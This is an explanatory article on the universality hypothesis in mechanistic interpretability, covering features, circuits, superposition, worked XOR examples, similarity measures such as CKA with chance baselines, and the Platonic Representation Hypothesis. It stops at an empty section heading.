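# The universality hypothesis in mechanistic interpretability

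## The claim and where it came from

The universality hypothesis is the claim that neural networks trained separately form analogous internal features and connect them into analogous circuits. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain a network's behaviour by examining the computations inside it. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues gave the hypothesis its usual wording in *Zoom In* (2020), as the last of three claims they called speculative. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), Barez, Wu and colleagues list universality among the field's core hypotheses and add that nobody has rigorously proven any of them.

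The question matters because taking a network apart is slow. Olah and colleagues mention thousands of hours spent on individual neurons, and most of their examples come from a single image classifier. If other networks contain the same parts, much of that work carries over to them; otherwise, researchers have to start again with every new model.

### Neurons, features and circuits

A neural network turns an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, into an output by passing numbers through a series of layers, each made up of many units called neurons. A neuron multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products and, in a common design, replaces a negative total with zero. The result is the neuron's activation on that input. For example, if a neuron has weights of 2 and −1 and the incoming numbers are 3 and 4, its activation is 6 − 4 = 2. If the incoming numbers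 are 3 and 7, the total is 6 − 7 = −1, so the activation is 0.

Training starts from random weights and adjusts them, example after example, to improve the network's outputs. A number called the seed fixes the random choices, so two runs that differ only in seed start from different weights and generally finish with different ones. Part of that difference is trivial, because shuffling the neurons within a layer, and their outgoing weights to match, produces a network that computes exactly the same thing. Neuron 12 in one network therefore has no particular reason to correspond to neuron 12 in another, and anyone comparing two networks must first work out which neuron goes with which.

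A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as an edge at a certain angle or a floppy ear. Sometimes a single neuron represents a feature, so that its activation is high when the picture contains a floppy ear and low otherwise. More generally, a feature corresponds to a direction, meaning a fixed weighted combination of the activations in a layer. For example, if 0.6 times the activation of neuron A plus 0.8 times the activation of neuron B is high when the picture contains a floppy ear and low otherwise, then the direction (0.6, 0.8) represents floppy ears, even if neither neuron tracks them well alone. Barez and colleagues use the word "feature" more broadly to include curved structures in the space of activations, and they require that altering a feature change the network's behaviour as we would expect from its supposed meaning.

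A circuit is a set of features and the weights connecting them, which together compute something. *Zoom In* gives an example from InceptionV1, an image classifier with around 10,000 neurons. A neuron in one of its middle-to-late layers detects cars. Its weights connect it to window features in the upper part of the region it covers and wheel features in the lower part. These features, the car neuron and the weights between them form a circuit. Its algorithm, which detects a car when windows appear above wheels, can be described without mentioning any weight.

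Many neurons are hard to interpret this way. One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Olah and colleagues checked whether the three shared some subtle property and concluded that they did not, because the neuron responds separately to whiskers and eyes, to furry legs, and to shiny car fronts. Neurons like this are called polysemantic. They make circuits hard to read because a single weight between two neurons with five meanings each stands for 25 possible connections.

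The usual explanation is superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has neurons by representing them as overlapping directions. For example, a layer that holds just two numbers, which may be negative, can store three features as arrows of length 1 in the plane, 120 degrees apart. When only the first feature is present, at strength 1, measuring along the three arrows gives 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and setting negative values to zero removes the error. When two features are present together at strength 1, each measures 0.5 instead of 1. The scheme therefore causes little error overall if features seldom occur together. It also works better in larger layers, because a space of n dimensions has only n perpendicular directions but exponentially many nearly perpendicular ones.

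The car circuit in InceptionV1 seems to be a real instance of superposition. The layer after the car neuron has no dedicated car detector, and the car feature is spread over several neurons that mainly detect dogs. Still, Barez and colleagues caution that superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models, and that polysemantic neurons can arise even in networks with enough neurons to give every feature its own.

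Researchers now often try to undo superposition with a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. If h is the list of activations, D is the dictionary and z is the amount of each dictionary direction, training adjusts D and z to make ‖h − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁ small. The first term penalises a poor reconstruction of h, and the second, weighted by λ, penalises the use of many directions at once. A photograph of a dog beside a car might be represented as 3 times a dog direction plus 2 times a car direction. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, used this method to extract a large number of interpretable features from a small one-layer language model. Dictionary directions are useful for studying universality because researchers can compare them between two networks even when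 individual neurons respond to mixtures of features. However, training an autoencoder is sensitive to its random starting point, so two dictionaries can differ for reasons unrelated to the networks being compared.

### Gabor filters and convergent learning

The idea that separate networks learn the same features began with a widely accepted observation about networks trained on natural images. Their first layer nearly always develops colour blobs and Gabor filters (small striped patterns that respond to edges at a particular angle). Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014) noted in *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* that this happens with different image collections and quite different training objectives, including some that use no labels. It happens so regularly that researchers who get anything else suspect badly chosen settings or a software bug.

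The last layer of a classifier has one output for each category, so its features must depend on the task. Yosinski and colleagues called first-layer features general and last-layer features specific, and tried to find where in the network features change from general to specific. They randomly split the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, into two halves and trained an eight-layer network on each. Then they froze the first few layers of one network and trained new upper layers on the other half's categories. Layers one and two transferred almost perfectly. Accuracy fell slightly with three transferred layers and more noticeably with four to seven.

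Specificity explains only part of that loss. Accuracy also fell in the middle layers when the researchers froze a network's own lower layers and retrained the rest on the same categories. This suggests that neurons in neighbouring layers had adapted to each other in ways that the new upper layers could not relearn. The experiment is also limited as evidence about universality, because it measures whether one network's features are useful for another task. A network trained on that task from scratch might have formed different features that were just as good.

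In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) asked whether networks that differ only in their random starting weights learn the same features. They trained four such networks on ImageNet, all with nearly the same design as AlexNet, the network that won the 2012 ImageNet competition. The four reached almost the same accuracy, classifying between 58.65% and 58.84% of validation images correctly.

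Li and colleagues recorded the activation of every unit over the whole validation set and computed the correlation between each unit of one network and each unit in the same layer of another. A correlation of 1 means two activations rise and fall in perfect proportion, and 0 means they have no linear relation. They then paired the units in two ways. The first method matched each unit with the one it correlated with most, even if several units shared the same match. The second paired units one-to-one to maximize the total correlation.

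Some units in one network had a nearly perfect match in the other, but many had no useful match. In the first convolutional layer, 17% of units had no match with a correlation above 0.5. The share rose to 37% in the second layer, 63% in the third and 92% in the fourth, then fell to 75% in the fifth. The pattern does not seem to be an artefact of using correlation. When the authors switched to mutual information, which also captures non-linear relations, seven of the eight best pairs in the first layer stayed the same.

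A unit with no close match in another network may still represent a feature that the other network has learned. Li and colleagues suggested that one network might use six units to represent human faces while another uses five. The two sets could carry the same information, but one-to-one matching would still pair one of the six with an unrelated unit. They therefore tried to predict each unit in one network from a weighted sum of units in the other, with a penalty that pushed most of the weights to zero. Reasonably good predictions took an average of 4.7 units in the first layer and 2.5 in the second. Predictions for the third, fourth and fifth layers were poor even without the penalty, and Li and colleagues said they did not fully understand why.

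They concluded that networks learn some features reliably and others only sometimes, and that small groups of units in different networks represent the same information but divide it up differently. The second finding is better supported for the early layers than for the later ones, where the sparse predictions failed. The study also held the architecture and training images constant, so it tested only the effect of changing the seed. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, nonetheless trace research on universality back to this paper and treat "convergent learning" as another name for universality.

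### "Zoom In" and its three claims

*Zoom In* appeared on 10 March 2020 as the opening essay of the Circuits thread, a series of short articles in the online journal *Distill*. The plan was to go through InceptionV1 neuron by neuron and try to understand each one and its connections. *Distill* asked readers to treat the articles as early-stage exploratory research.

The essay makes three claims. The first is that features are the fundamental unit of neural networks, that they correspond to directions, and that researchers can rigorously study and understand them. The second is that weights connect features into circuits, which researchers can also rigorously study and understand. The third, headed "Universality", reads in full: "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks."

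That sentence goes well beyond anything Li and colleagues had tested. It covers circuits as well as features, and it covers networks that differ in design and in task. Olah and colleagues were open about this. They modelled their list on three claims about cells that the biologist Theodor Schwann made in 1839. Two survive in modern cell theory: that the cell is the basic unit of living things, and that it is both a distinct entity and a building block of organisms. The other, that cells form the way crystals do, was badly wrong. Olah and colleagues thought it worthwhile to state a strong version of an idea even if it might prove just as wrong. They also acknowledged that others had already proposed universality.

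Their case for the hypothesis began with an argument from continuity. Researchers generally accept that the first layer of an image network learns Gabor filters. If later layers also contain meaningful features, it would not be surprising if the same ones recurred across networks. If the same features recur in several layers, they would naturally connect in the same ways. This argument makes the hypothesis plausible but does little to establish it. The fourth-layer figures in *Convergent Learning* show how far agreement between single units can fall within a few layers of the input, though they may understate the agreement if features are directions that don't correspond to single units.

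Olah and colleagues had the opposite concern about the earlier evidence, that a high correlation might overstate what two networks share. For example, one network might have a neuron that detects the texture of fur, while another has a neuron that detects the whole body of a dog. Photographs of dogs nearly always contain fur, so the two activations would rise and fall together over a large set of photographs, even though the neurons do importantly different things. A sceptic who thinks that image networks only detect texture can therefore accept every correlation in the literature without changing their mind, because the correlations do not show what either neuron detects.

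They asked researchers to characterise several features carefully, and then show that those same features, not just correlated ones, form across many models. For circuits, researchers would also have to find analogous features over several layers of several models and show that the same structure of weights forms between them in each. Comparing weights makes the test stricter because it can distinguish features that respond to similar images. A fur detector and a dog-body detector may respond alike to most photographs, but one would expect only the dog-body detector to draw on head and leg features in the previous layer.

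Nobody had run this test in 2020, and the authors called their evidence "anecdotal". They had seen a couple of low-level features, curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors, recur in image networks with several architectures and in networks trained on a different dataset. They therefore suspected that the hypothesis was likely true, but left open whether these features were typical.

### What depends on the answer

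The research programme depends on the other two claims, because it would have nothing to study if networks had no meaningful features or no intelligible circuits. Olah and colleagues judged that it could survive the failure of universality, but that whether universality held would largely determine what kind of research was worth doing. They made a comparison to biology. If every species had cells with entirely different organelles and proteins, or every animal had an anatomy unrelated to any other, there would be little point in a general science of cells or of anatomy, and biologists would probably study only humans and a few domestic animals.

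They described three possible situations for interpretability. If universality is true in the strongest sense, researchers could compile a "periodic table of visual features" and look for its entries in each new model. They thought this catalogue might even extend to brains. If the hypothesis is mostly false, it would make sense to focus on a handful of models that matter to society and hope that these "stop changing every year". If the truth is in between, some lessons carry over from model to model, and researchers would have to find out which ones do and learn the others afresh each time.

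The earlier work concerned image networks, but in 2022 Olsson and colleagues applied the idea to language models. They described induction heads as a universal pattern among attention heads, the components that carry information from one position in a text to another. They granted that heads with the same attention pattern in different models are only "kind of analogous" to the shared features of vision research, but held that their analysis of the weights inside induction heads extended the claim to circuits.

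## Strong and weak versions, and what would confirm or refute each

*Zoom In* left open how similar two features or circuits must be to count as "analogous". Later authors have split the hypothesis into strong and weak versions, but not all of them define the two versions the same way. The same result can therefore support strong universality under one definition and only weak universality under another.

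### Three ways to divide strong from weak

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, defined strong universality as the claim that the same features and circuits arise in all models trained in similar ways. In their weak version, there are underlying principles, but each model implements them with somewhat arbitrary features and circuits. They drew this distinction because the small networks they trained on group composition, a generalisation of addition, all seemed to use one algorithm but implemented it with different features. They counted this as evidence for the weak version and against the strong one. The weak version would still allow the "periodic table" that Olah and colleagues hoped for, a list of every possible feature from which each network would contain a selection.

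Bereska and Gavves (2024), in their review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, keep the distinction between strong and weak versions but change both definitions. In their strong version, the same "core" features and circuits arise in all networks trained on similar tasks and data with similar techniques. The word "core" makes the claim harder to refute, because a defender can reply that any feature missing from a network was not a core one, unless somebody listed the core features beforehand. Their weak version is more demanding than the one in *A Toy Model of Universality*. Under it, models generally converge on analogous solutions, while the features and circuits that implement those solutions vary with training settings, seeds and architecture. Networks that obeyed common principles but arrived at quite different solutions would fit the weak version in *A Toy Model of Universality*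 but count against Bereska and Gavves's.

Barez and colleagues instead divide the hypothesis by level. They define weak universality as convergence in the algorithms or computational patterns that models implement, even if the models encode them differently, and strong universality as convergence of the internal representations themselves towards a shared form. If two networks had identical features but connected them differently, strong universality would hold under this definition because the representations agree, but fail under Chughtai and colleagues' definition because the circuits differ. Barez and colleagues also list recurring features and circuits as support for weak universality, whereas a feature that recurred in every network would support the strong version in *A Toy Model of Universality*, at least for that feature.

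From here on, "strong" and "weak" have the meanings Chughtai and colleagues gave them. Their strong version is the closest of the three to the wording of *Zoom In*, which makes its claim about features and circuits together.

### Features, circuits and algorithms can come apart

A task small enough to check by hand shows why the level matters. XOR takes two inputs, a and b, each either 0 or 1, and returns 1 if exactly one of them is 1. ReLU(x) stands for the usual step of setting negative numbers to zero. Each of these networks computes XOR with two hidden neurons:

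- Network A: ReLU(a + b) − 2 ReLU(a + b − 1)
- Network B: ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b − a)
- Network C: −ReLU(2a + 2b − 2) + 0.1 ReLU(10a + 10b)

| Input (a, b) | Hidden neurons in A | Hidden neurons in B | Hidden neurons in C | Output of A, B and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 10 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 10 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 2, 1 | 0, 0 | 2, 20 | 0 |

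A and B give the same output on all four inputs, yet no hidden neuron in A matches one in B. A's first neuron counts the ones, and its second is active only when both inputs are 1. The output is the count, minus 2 if both inputs are 1. In B, one neuron is active only when a is 1 and b is 0, the other only when b is 1 and a is 0, and the output adds them. So A and B have different features, circuits and algorithms. Someone who had studied only A could therefore wrongly predict how B behaves on an unfamiliar input. For example, if a and b are both 0.5, A outputs 1 and B outputs 0.

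C is A with its two neurons swapped and rescaled, though it looks unlike either of the other networks. Its first neuron is A's second multiplied by 2, its second is A's first multiplied by 10, and its output weights are smaller to compensate. A and C give the same output for every possible input, including fractions.

Two networks can also share an algorithm without sharing features. Network D, which computes ReLU(2 − a − b) − 2 ReLU(1 − a − b), counts zeros where A counts ones, so neither of its neurons behaves like either of A's. But both networks count one kind of digit and cancel the total if it reaches two. Networks can also share features but connect them differently. A deeper network could compute A's count first and then obtain A's "both are 1" neuron from the count, as ReLU(count − 1), instead of directly from the inputs.

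Even a fully known circuit may not settle which algorithm a network uses. In A, the first neuron minus the second gives 0, 1, 1 and 1 on the four inputs, which is OR (at least one input is 1). We can therefore describe A as counting the ones and correcting the total, or as computing OR and subtracting AND, and both descriptions are exact. Sun and Toneva (2026) point out in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* that this problem is a general one in interpretability research, citing a result by Méloux and colleagues that one algorithm can correspond to many circuits and one circuit to many algorithms.

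### What "the same" may ignore

To call A and C the same, we have to ignore the order and scale of the neurons. Shuffling the neurons in a ReLU layer doesn't change the network's function, and neither does multiplying a neuron's activation by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by that number. A definition of universality that treated A and C as different would make the hypothesis false for trivial reasons.

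Rotating a layer's activations makes each new coordinate a mix of several old ones but preserves distances and angles. If the next set of weights includes the reverse rotation, the output doesn't change. However, ReLU acts on each neuron separately, so a rotation before it can change the output. For example, ReLU turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we first rotate (1, −1) by 90 degrees anticlockwise, we get (1, 1), which ReLU doesn't change, and rotating back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). The individual neurons in such a layer are therefore part of how the network works, and Barez and colleagues say that the layer has a privileged basis.

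They contrast this with the residual stream of a transformer, the design behind most language models. The residual stream is a list of numbers that every layer reads from and adds to, and no operation singles out its individual coordinates. Two transformers could therefore be identical except for a rotation of the residual stream, in which case a feature direction copied from one to the other would have no particular meaning.

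McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, argues that something like this is the normal relation between transformers that differ only in seed. McCann studied a tiny two-layer transformer that checks nested brackets and nine training runs of Pythia-70m, an open language model with about 70 million parameters. McCann trained a sparse autoencoder on one run, applied it to the residual streams of the others, and measured explained variance, which is 1 for perfect reconstruction and 0 for always guessing the average. In most layers the autoencoder scored below 0 on the other runs. Applying the single rotation that best aligned each pair of runs' activations raised the scores to between 0.85 and 0.99 for Pythia. The fitted rotations were large and statistically resembled random draws from all possible rotations.

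McCann proposes that features and circuits recur only up to rotation, so two networks have the same features if some rotation aligns their feature directions. For a single feature this condition is always met, because some rotation will carry any direction onto any other. It is a real test only if the same rotation must align thousands of features at once.

The reconstruction scores are weaker evidence for this than they look. On the bracket model, McCann also ran the autoencoder on random noise with the same averages and correlations as the real activations. The noise scored between 0.94 and 0.98, and rotated activations from another run scored about 0.98. A high score therefore shows that the rotation matched the overall shape of the activations, but it is little evidence about individual features. A more direct check is whether a feature is active on the same text in both runs. For Pythia,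 the average correlation rose from nearly zero to between 0.25 and 0.44 after rotation, depending on the layer, and between 15% and 51% of features had a correlation above 0.5. McCann describes what rotation leaves unexplained as small, but these figures are consistent with many features not recurring.

The circuits matched less well. Even after McCann searched for the reordering, rescaling and rotation that would best align the weights of different bracket models, the weights differed by far more than the limit set in advance. The effects of removing components were only moderately correlated between runs (0.52 to 0.69). Even if features recur up to rotation, the circuits that produce them may vary.

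### What is lost as the description gets looser

Each further difference that a comparison ignores makes matches easier to find and less informative. Suppose two networks match if each one's neurons can be computed from the other's as weighted sums plus constants. A and D then match, because D's first neuron is 2 minus A's first, and D's second is 1 minus A's first plus A's second. A and B still do not match, and no other way of computing one network's neurons from the other's could make them match. A's hidden neurons take the same values on (0, 1) and (1, 0), which B's distinguish, while B's take the same values on (0, 0) and (1, 1), which A's distinguish.

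Now suppose we ask only whether the two hidden layers share a direction. A and B pass, because A's first neuron minus twice its second equals B's first neuron plus its second. That shared direction is the answer to XOR. Any network that solves the task must have such a direction if its output is a weighted sum of its hidden neurons. All such networks therefore match under this loose description, so we can't learn from a match how they solve the task.

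Algorithms raise the same difficulty. For modular addition, which keeps only the remainder of a sum, earlier researchers had reported networks with different circuits and taken them to be running different algorithms. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, accept that the circuits differ but argue that they all implement one abstract algorithm. They compare an abstract algorithm to breadth-first search, a way of exploring a graph that programmers can implement with different data structures, producing quite different machine code. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) also argues that these networks have much in common, but describes their activations as a single class of geometric shapes. Whether modular addition is a counterexample to universality thus depends partly on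 how much detail we include in the description.

Sun and Toneva found that defining "algorithm" without fixing a level of detail leads to absurd conclusions about which algorithms are equivalent, so they compare algorithms only at a chosen level. Their test compares two networks without requiring anyone to write the algorithm down. They make variants of each network by altering components that play no part in the behaviour of interest, then check whether the network's activations are closer to those of its own variant or to those of the other network. If both networks use the same algorithm, the variant should be closer only about half the time, which gives a score of 1. The score falls to 0 if the variant is always closer.

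Sun and Toneva tried this on transformers they had built by hand to check whether a list of ten numbers contains each of 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the designs sorted the list and inspected the result, and the other two used counting to detect duplicates. They generated 100 versions of each design, all at least 96% accurate. The average score was 0.43 among the sorting designs and 0.01 between sorting and counting designs. The sorting designs could reasonably count as four algorithms or as one, so a study should settle the level of detail before comparing networks. The method also assumes that researchers can already tell which components matter for the behaviour, so they still need to find circuits.

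For circuits, *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) lists five respects in which two models might correspond: what a component does, when it forms during training, where it sits, how it interacts with other components, and which region of the space of weights or activations it occupies. Trott treats shared function as the minimum. He examined attention heads that draw mainly on the preceding word or word fragment, using nine random seeds for each of four sizes of Pythia. The heads generally appeared between training steps 512 and 2,000, but their positions varied much more, so the case for calling them the same head is stronger for timing than for location. Trott identified the heads by their attention patterns, which he says is necessary but not sufficient to establish what they do.

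### Which networks, and how many of them

A claim of universality must also specify which networks it covers. Trott describes a model by its architecture, initial weights and training data, each of which can vary. The narrowest claim covers networks that differ only in seed. Wider claims add other architectures, other datasets and finally other tasks, as *Zoom In* did. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) collects reports of similar representations across nearly all of these differences, including between networks trained with and without labels, and even between vision and language models. Those reports concern representations, so they do not by themselves show that the circuits are similar.

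If some networks that differ only in seed lack a feature, the claim that every network has it also fails for any wider range of networks. But if they all have the feature, that doesn't show whether other architectures do. The best place to look for counterexamples is therefore among networks that differ only in seed, while the strongest confirmation would come from networks with little in common. A claim about networks trained on different tasks should be limited to features that help with both tasks, because we can't expect a network trained only to play chess to have a floppy-ear detector.

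Versions of the hypothesis also differ in how many networks within the range must agree. If the claim is about every network, one clear counterexample refutes it, and no number of successes can prove it. If 14% of networks lacked a certain feature, twenty independently trained networks would still all contain it about 5% of the time (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05). A claim about most networks can be true despite exceptions, but researchers then have to say which population they are sampling from. Trott notes that nobody has worked out what a representative sample of language models would be.

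The easiest claim to establish is that networks agree more than chance would predict. Testing it requires a null baseline, which is the agreement expected between networks that share nothing of the relevant kind. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) compares 162 trained models and reports an average universality score of 0.196 for their dimensions and 0.030 for random noise. A gap like this is good evidence that the models have something in common, but it does not show that any particular feature occurs in most of them.

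A universality claim can also cover many networks but only a few features. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) is about neurons with a consistent meaning across separately trained copies of GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. Such neurons might appear in every copy yet make up only a small part of each. Strong universality would require the other important features to appear in every copy too.

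### Tests for each version

Weak universality risks being unfalsifiable, because whatever features researchers find in a set of networks, they can usually describe a family afterwards that includes all of them. The weak version makes a testable prediction only if someone specifies the family before examining new networks. Chughtai and colleagues could do this because group theory provides a complete list of the features they were looking for. Nobody has such a list for photographs or English text.

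The table applies the strong and weak versions to each level separately. In the last pair of rows, "strong" means only that all networks run the same algorithm. If they ran it with different features, universality would be strong for the algorithm but weak for the networks as a whole. Several tests use ablation, removing or replacing a component to see whether behaviour depends on it.

| Level and version | What would confirm it | What would refute it | Kind of study |
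|---|---|---|---|
| Features, strong | Every important feature of one network occurs in all the others and responds to the same things, even on inputs designed to separate it from similar features | A network lacks a feature that an equally accurate network, trained in a similar way, depends on | Match neurons or sparse-autoencoder features across many seeds, then check them with designed inputs and ablation |
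| Features, weak | A list drawn up in advance covers nearly all the features in new networks, though each has a different selection | New networks keep depending on features that are not on the list | Train small networks on tasks with a known set of possible features, or test a catalogue from some large models on others |
| Circuits, strong | Matching features have the same pattern of weights between them in every network, and ablating matching parts has the same effects | Two networks share features but compute them from different earlier features | Trace one circuit through several layers in many networks and compare weights and ablations |
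| Circuits, weak | Circuits differ in detail, but all consist of connection patterns specified in advance | Networks perform the task with circuits that contain none of those patterns | Search for circuits for one behaviour across seeds, sizes and architectures |
| Algorithms, strong | All networks carry out the same steps, at a level of detail fixed in advance, and respond alike when researchers alter those steps | Two networks solve the task by different steps, as A and B do | Alter intermediate values and compare the results with the algorithm's predictions, or apply Sun and Toneva's test |
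| Algorithms, weak | A short list of algorithms, fixed in advance, covers every new network | New networks keep turning out to use algorithms that are not on the list | Run the same tests on many networks, with varied training settings |

Most of the refutations require showing that a network lacks something, and a failed search is poor evidence of that if the method is unreliable. For example, a sparse autoencoder may miss a feature that the network represents. One control is to train two autoencoders on the same network, starting from different random weights, and see how many of their features match. If only 70% match, 70% agreement between two separately trained networks would be no evidence that the networks differ.

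## How much agreement to expect by chance

Two networks with nothing in common can still score well on a measure of similarity. Linear centred kernel alignment (CKA), one of the most widely used measures, runs from 0 to 1. Two tables of random numbers, each with 1,000 rows for inputs and 1,000 columns for neurons, score about 0.5. With 10,000 rows, the score falls to about 0.09. A published CKA of 0.5 could therefore mean that two networks share a great deal or nothing, and readers can't tell which unless they know what unrelated networks of the same width would score on the same number of inputs.

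CKA compares two networks using the similarities between each network's responses to different inputs. With n inputs, these similarities form an n × n table for each network, K for one and L for the other. Each entry is the dot product of the network's activations on two inputs, after subtracting each neuron's average, and is high when the network responds to those inputs in similar ways. Linear CKA is ⟨K, L⟩ / (‖K‖ ‖L‖), where ⟨K, L⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries and ‖K‖ is the square root of ⟨K, K⟩. It equals 1 if one table is a positive multiple of the other. Rotating a network's activations doesn't change its table, so it doesn't change the score.

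Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap uses only the ranking of these similarities. For each input, each network has a list of the k other inputs to which it responds most similarly. The input's score is the number of inputs on both lists divided by k, so if k is 10 and the lists share three inputs, the score is 0.3. The score for the pair of networks is the average over all inputs.

### Estimating chance by shuffling

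Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, estimate the chance level of any such measure with a permutation test:

1. Run both networks on the same n inputs and compute the similarity score.
2. Shuffle the order of the inputs for one network only. The first network's response to a photograph of a dog might now sit beside the second network's response to a photograph of a bridge.
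3. Compute the score again with this wrong pairing.
4. Repeat with new shuffles, at least 200 times by their recommendation.
5. Sort the real score together with the shuffled ones and take the value 95% of the way up as the threshold. With 200 shuffles, this is the 191st of 201 values.

If the real score s is no higher than the threshold t, the calibrated score is 0. Otherwise it is (s − t) / (1 − t), so that perfect agreement still scores 1. For example, a real score of 0.6 with a threshold of 0.5 becomes 0.2. The test also gives a p-value, the share of the 201 scores (200 shuffled and one real) that are at least as high as the real score. The smallest possible p-value is therefore 1/201, or about 0.005.

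Shuffling changes only which input each response is matched to. It keeps everything else about each network's activations, including their width and any clusters. If the two networks' responses are unrelated, the real pairing is equivalent to another random shuffle, so it exceeds the threshold at most 5% of the time. This assumes that the inputs are interchangeable. They aren't if, for instance, a dataset contains ten photographs of each of 100 objects, so researchers then have to use restricted shuffles that keep each object's photographs together.

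### Why larger networks look more alike

Gröger and colleagues identify two ways a network's size inflates its scores. The first is width. Even if two layers of d neurons are unrelated, each neuron in one has a small accidental correlation with each neuron in the other. CKA depends on the squares of these correlations, which can't cancel out, so its chance level is of order d/n.

*From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact formula for the average CKA over all shuffles, √(r₁r₂) / (n − 1), where r₁ and r₂ are the effective dimensions of the two layers. The effective dimension is 1 if all the variation lies along one direction, and 10 if it is spread evenly over ten. For independent Gaussian noise with n rows and d columns, it is about nd/(n + d), which makes the chance level about d/(n + d). The 0.5 and 0.09 above come from this last formula, though neither paper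 works out those two cases. Real activations usually vary much more in some directions than in others, so their chance level tends to be lower than that of noise of the same width.

Width also inflates the scores of networks that do share something. Gröger and colleagues prove that, in a simple case, the measured CKA approaches 1 as the layers get wider and the number of inputs stays fixed, even if the true CKA is 0.25. They found a similar effect within two families of real vision networks that differed mainly in width, where the threshold rose with a pair's combined width (correlation 0.88).

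Nearest-neighbour overlap has a chance level of k/(n − 1), whatever the width. If two networks are unrelated, each network's list of an input's nearest neighbours is a random choice of k from the other n − 1 inputs, so any neighbour on the first list has a probability of k/(n − 1) of being on the second. For k = 10 and n = 1,024, the chance level is about 0.01.

The second source of inflation is depth. Researchers often don't know which layers correspond, so they compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best score. Two 12-layer networks allow 144 comparisons, and two 48-layer networks allow 2,304. If the scores were independent draws from a normal distribution, the best would on average be about 2.6 standard deviations above the mean for the 12-layer networks and 3.5 for the 48-layer networks. Gröger and colleagues show that searching M pairs raises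 the best score by at most on the order of √(log M) standard deviations, even if the scores are correlated. Neighbouring layers resemble each other, so the inflation is generally smaller than for independent draws.

To correct for searching over pairs of layers, one can apply the same shuffle to every layer of one network, find the best score again, and use the best scores from repeated shuffles to set the threshold. In simulations with unrelated networks of 2 to 128 layers, the uncorrected best score rose with depth. Calibrating the best score itself fixed this, but calibrating each pair of layers separately and then taking the maximum did not.

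Searching for matching features also produces some agreement by chance. If a researcher compares one feature direction with N random directions in a space of d dimensions, the highest cosine similarity (1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones) will be roughly √(2 ln N / d). For a dictionary of 25,000 directions and a layer of width 768, that is 0.16. The best of all 625 million pairs between two such dictionaries would have a cosine of about 0.23. These baselines assume that directions are spread evenly through the space. Learned directions tend to cluster in part of it, so their chance matches are closer.

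### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) makes the best-known claim that networks are becoming more alike. It proposes that networks trained with different objectives, on different data and even on different kinds of data, are converging towards a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave. Photographs and captions are like shadows of the same world, and a model that learned enough from either would represent that world in the same way. The hypothesis therefore predicts that more capable models will agree more.

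Huh and colleagues measured agreement mainly by nearest-neighbour overlap. They compared 78 vision models with varied architectures, objectives and training data, and found that models that performed well on a wide set of tasks were more like one another than those that performed badly. To compare vision with language, they gave Wikipedia images to vision models and the images' captions to language models, then checked whether both kinds of model found the same neighbours. Language models that were better at predicting text agreed more with the vision models. Language models that agreed more with DINOv2, a vision model trained without labels, also did better on tests of common sense and mathematics.

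The trend was clear, but agreement was modest. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) reports an overlap of 0.135 between DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA on the same kind of data, with 1,024 pairs and k = 10. That is about 14 times the chance level, but the two models still share fewer than two in ten neighbours.

The hypothesis also differs from universality in the sense of *Zoom In* because it concerns similarities between whole responses. Two networks can agree on these similarities without having the same features, as with Olah and colleagues' fur and dog-body detectors.

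### What survived calibration

Gröger and colleagues used their calibrated scores to repeat the comparison of vision and language models. They tested 204 pairs of models, from three families of language models and five of vision models, on 1,024 image–caption pairs, and took the best score over layers, as Huh and colleagues had done. The table shows the correlation between a language model's capability and its similarity to vision models. Unbiased CKA already includes a correction for chance, and the Procrustes score measures how closely one network's activations fit another's after the best rotation.

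| Measure | Correlation with capability, raw | Correlation with capability, calibrated |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Unbiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes (a smaller set of models) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Nearest-neighbour overlap, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Nearest-neighbour overlap, k = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The trend in the global measures, which depend on similarities between all pairs of inputs, mostly disappeared, while the trend in neighbour overlap barely changed. Gröger and colleagues concluded that networks are converging on which inputs are near each other, and named this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. The shared structure does not seem to include the distances to those neighbours. When they used a version of CKA that counts only very close neighbours, raw scores were near 1 but calibrated scores were about 0. They found the same contrast between global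 and local measures when comparing language models with video models.

All 204 pairs of vision and language models scored significantly above chance on both kinds of measure, so the models do have some global similarity. The evidence that this similarity increases with capability weakened, though a correlation of 0.45 is still some way from zero. Gröger and colleagues describe their hypothesis as a refinement of the Platonic one, since models that agreed on all distances would also agree on neighbours. They add that similarity has no true scale to check against, so they can report whether there is calibrated evidence of convergence but can't prove or disprove it.

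### Disputes over the reanalysis

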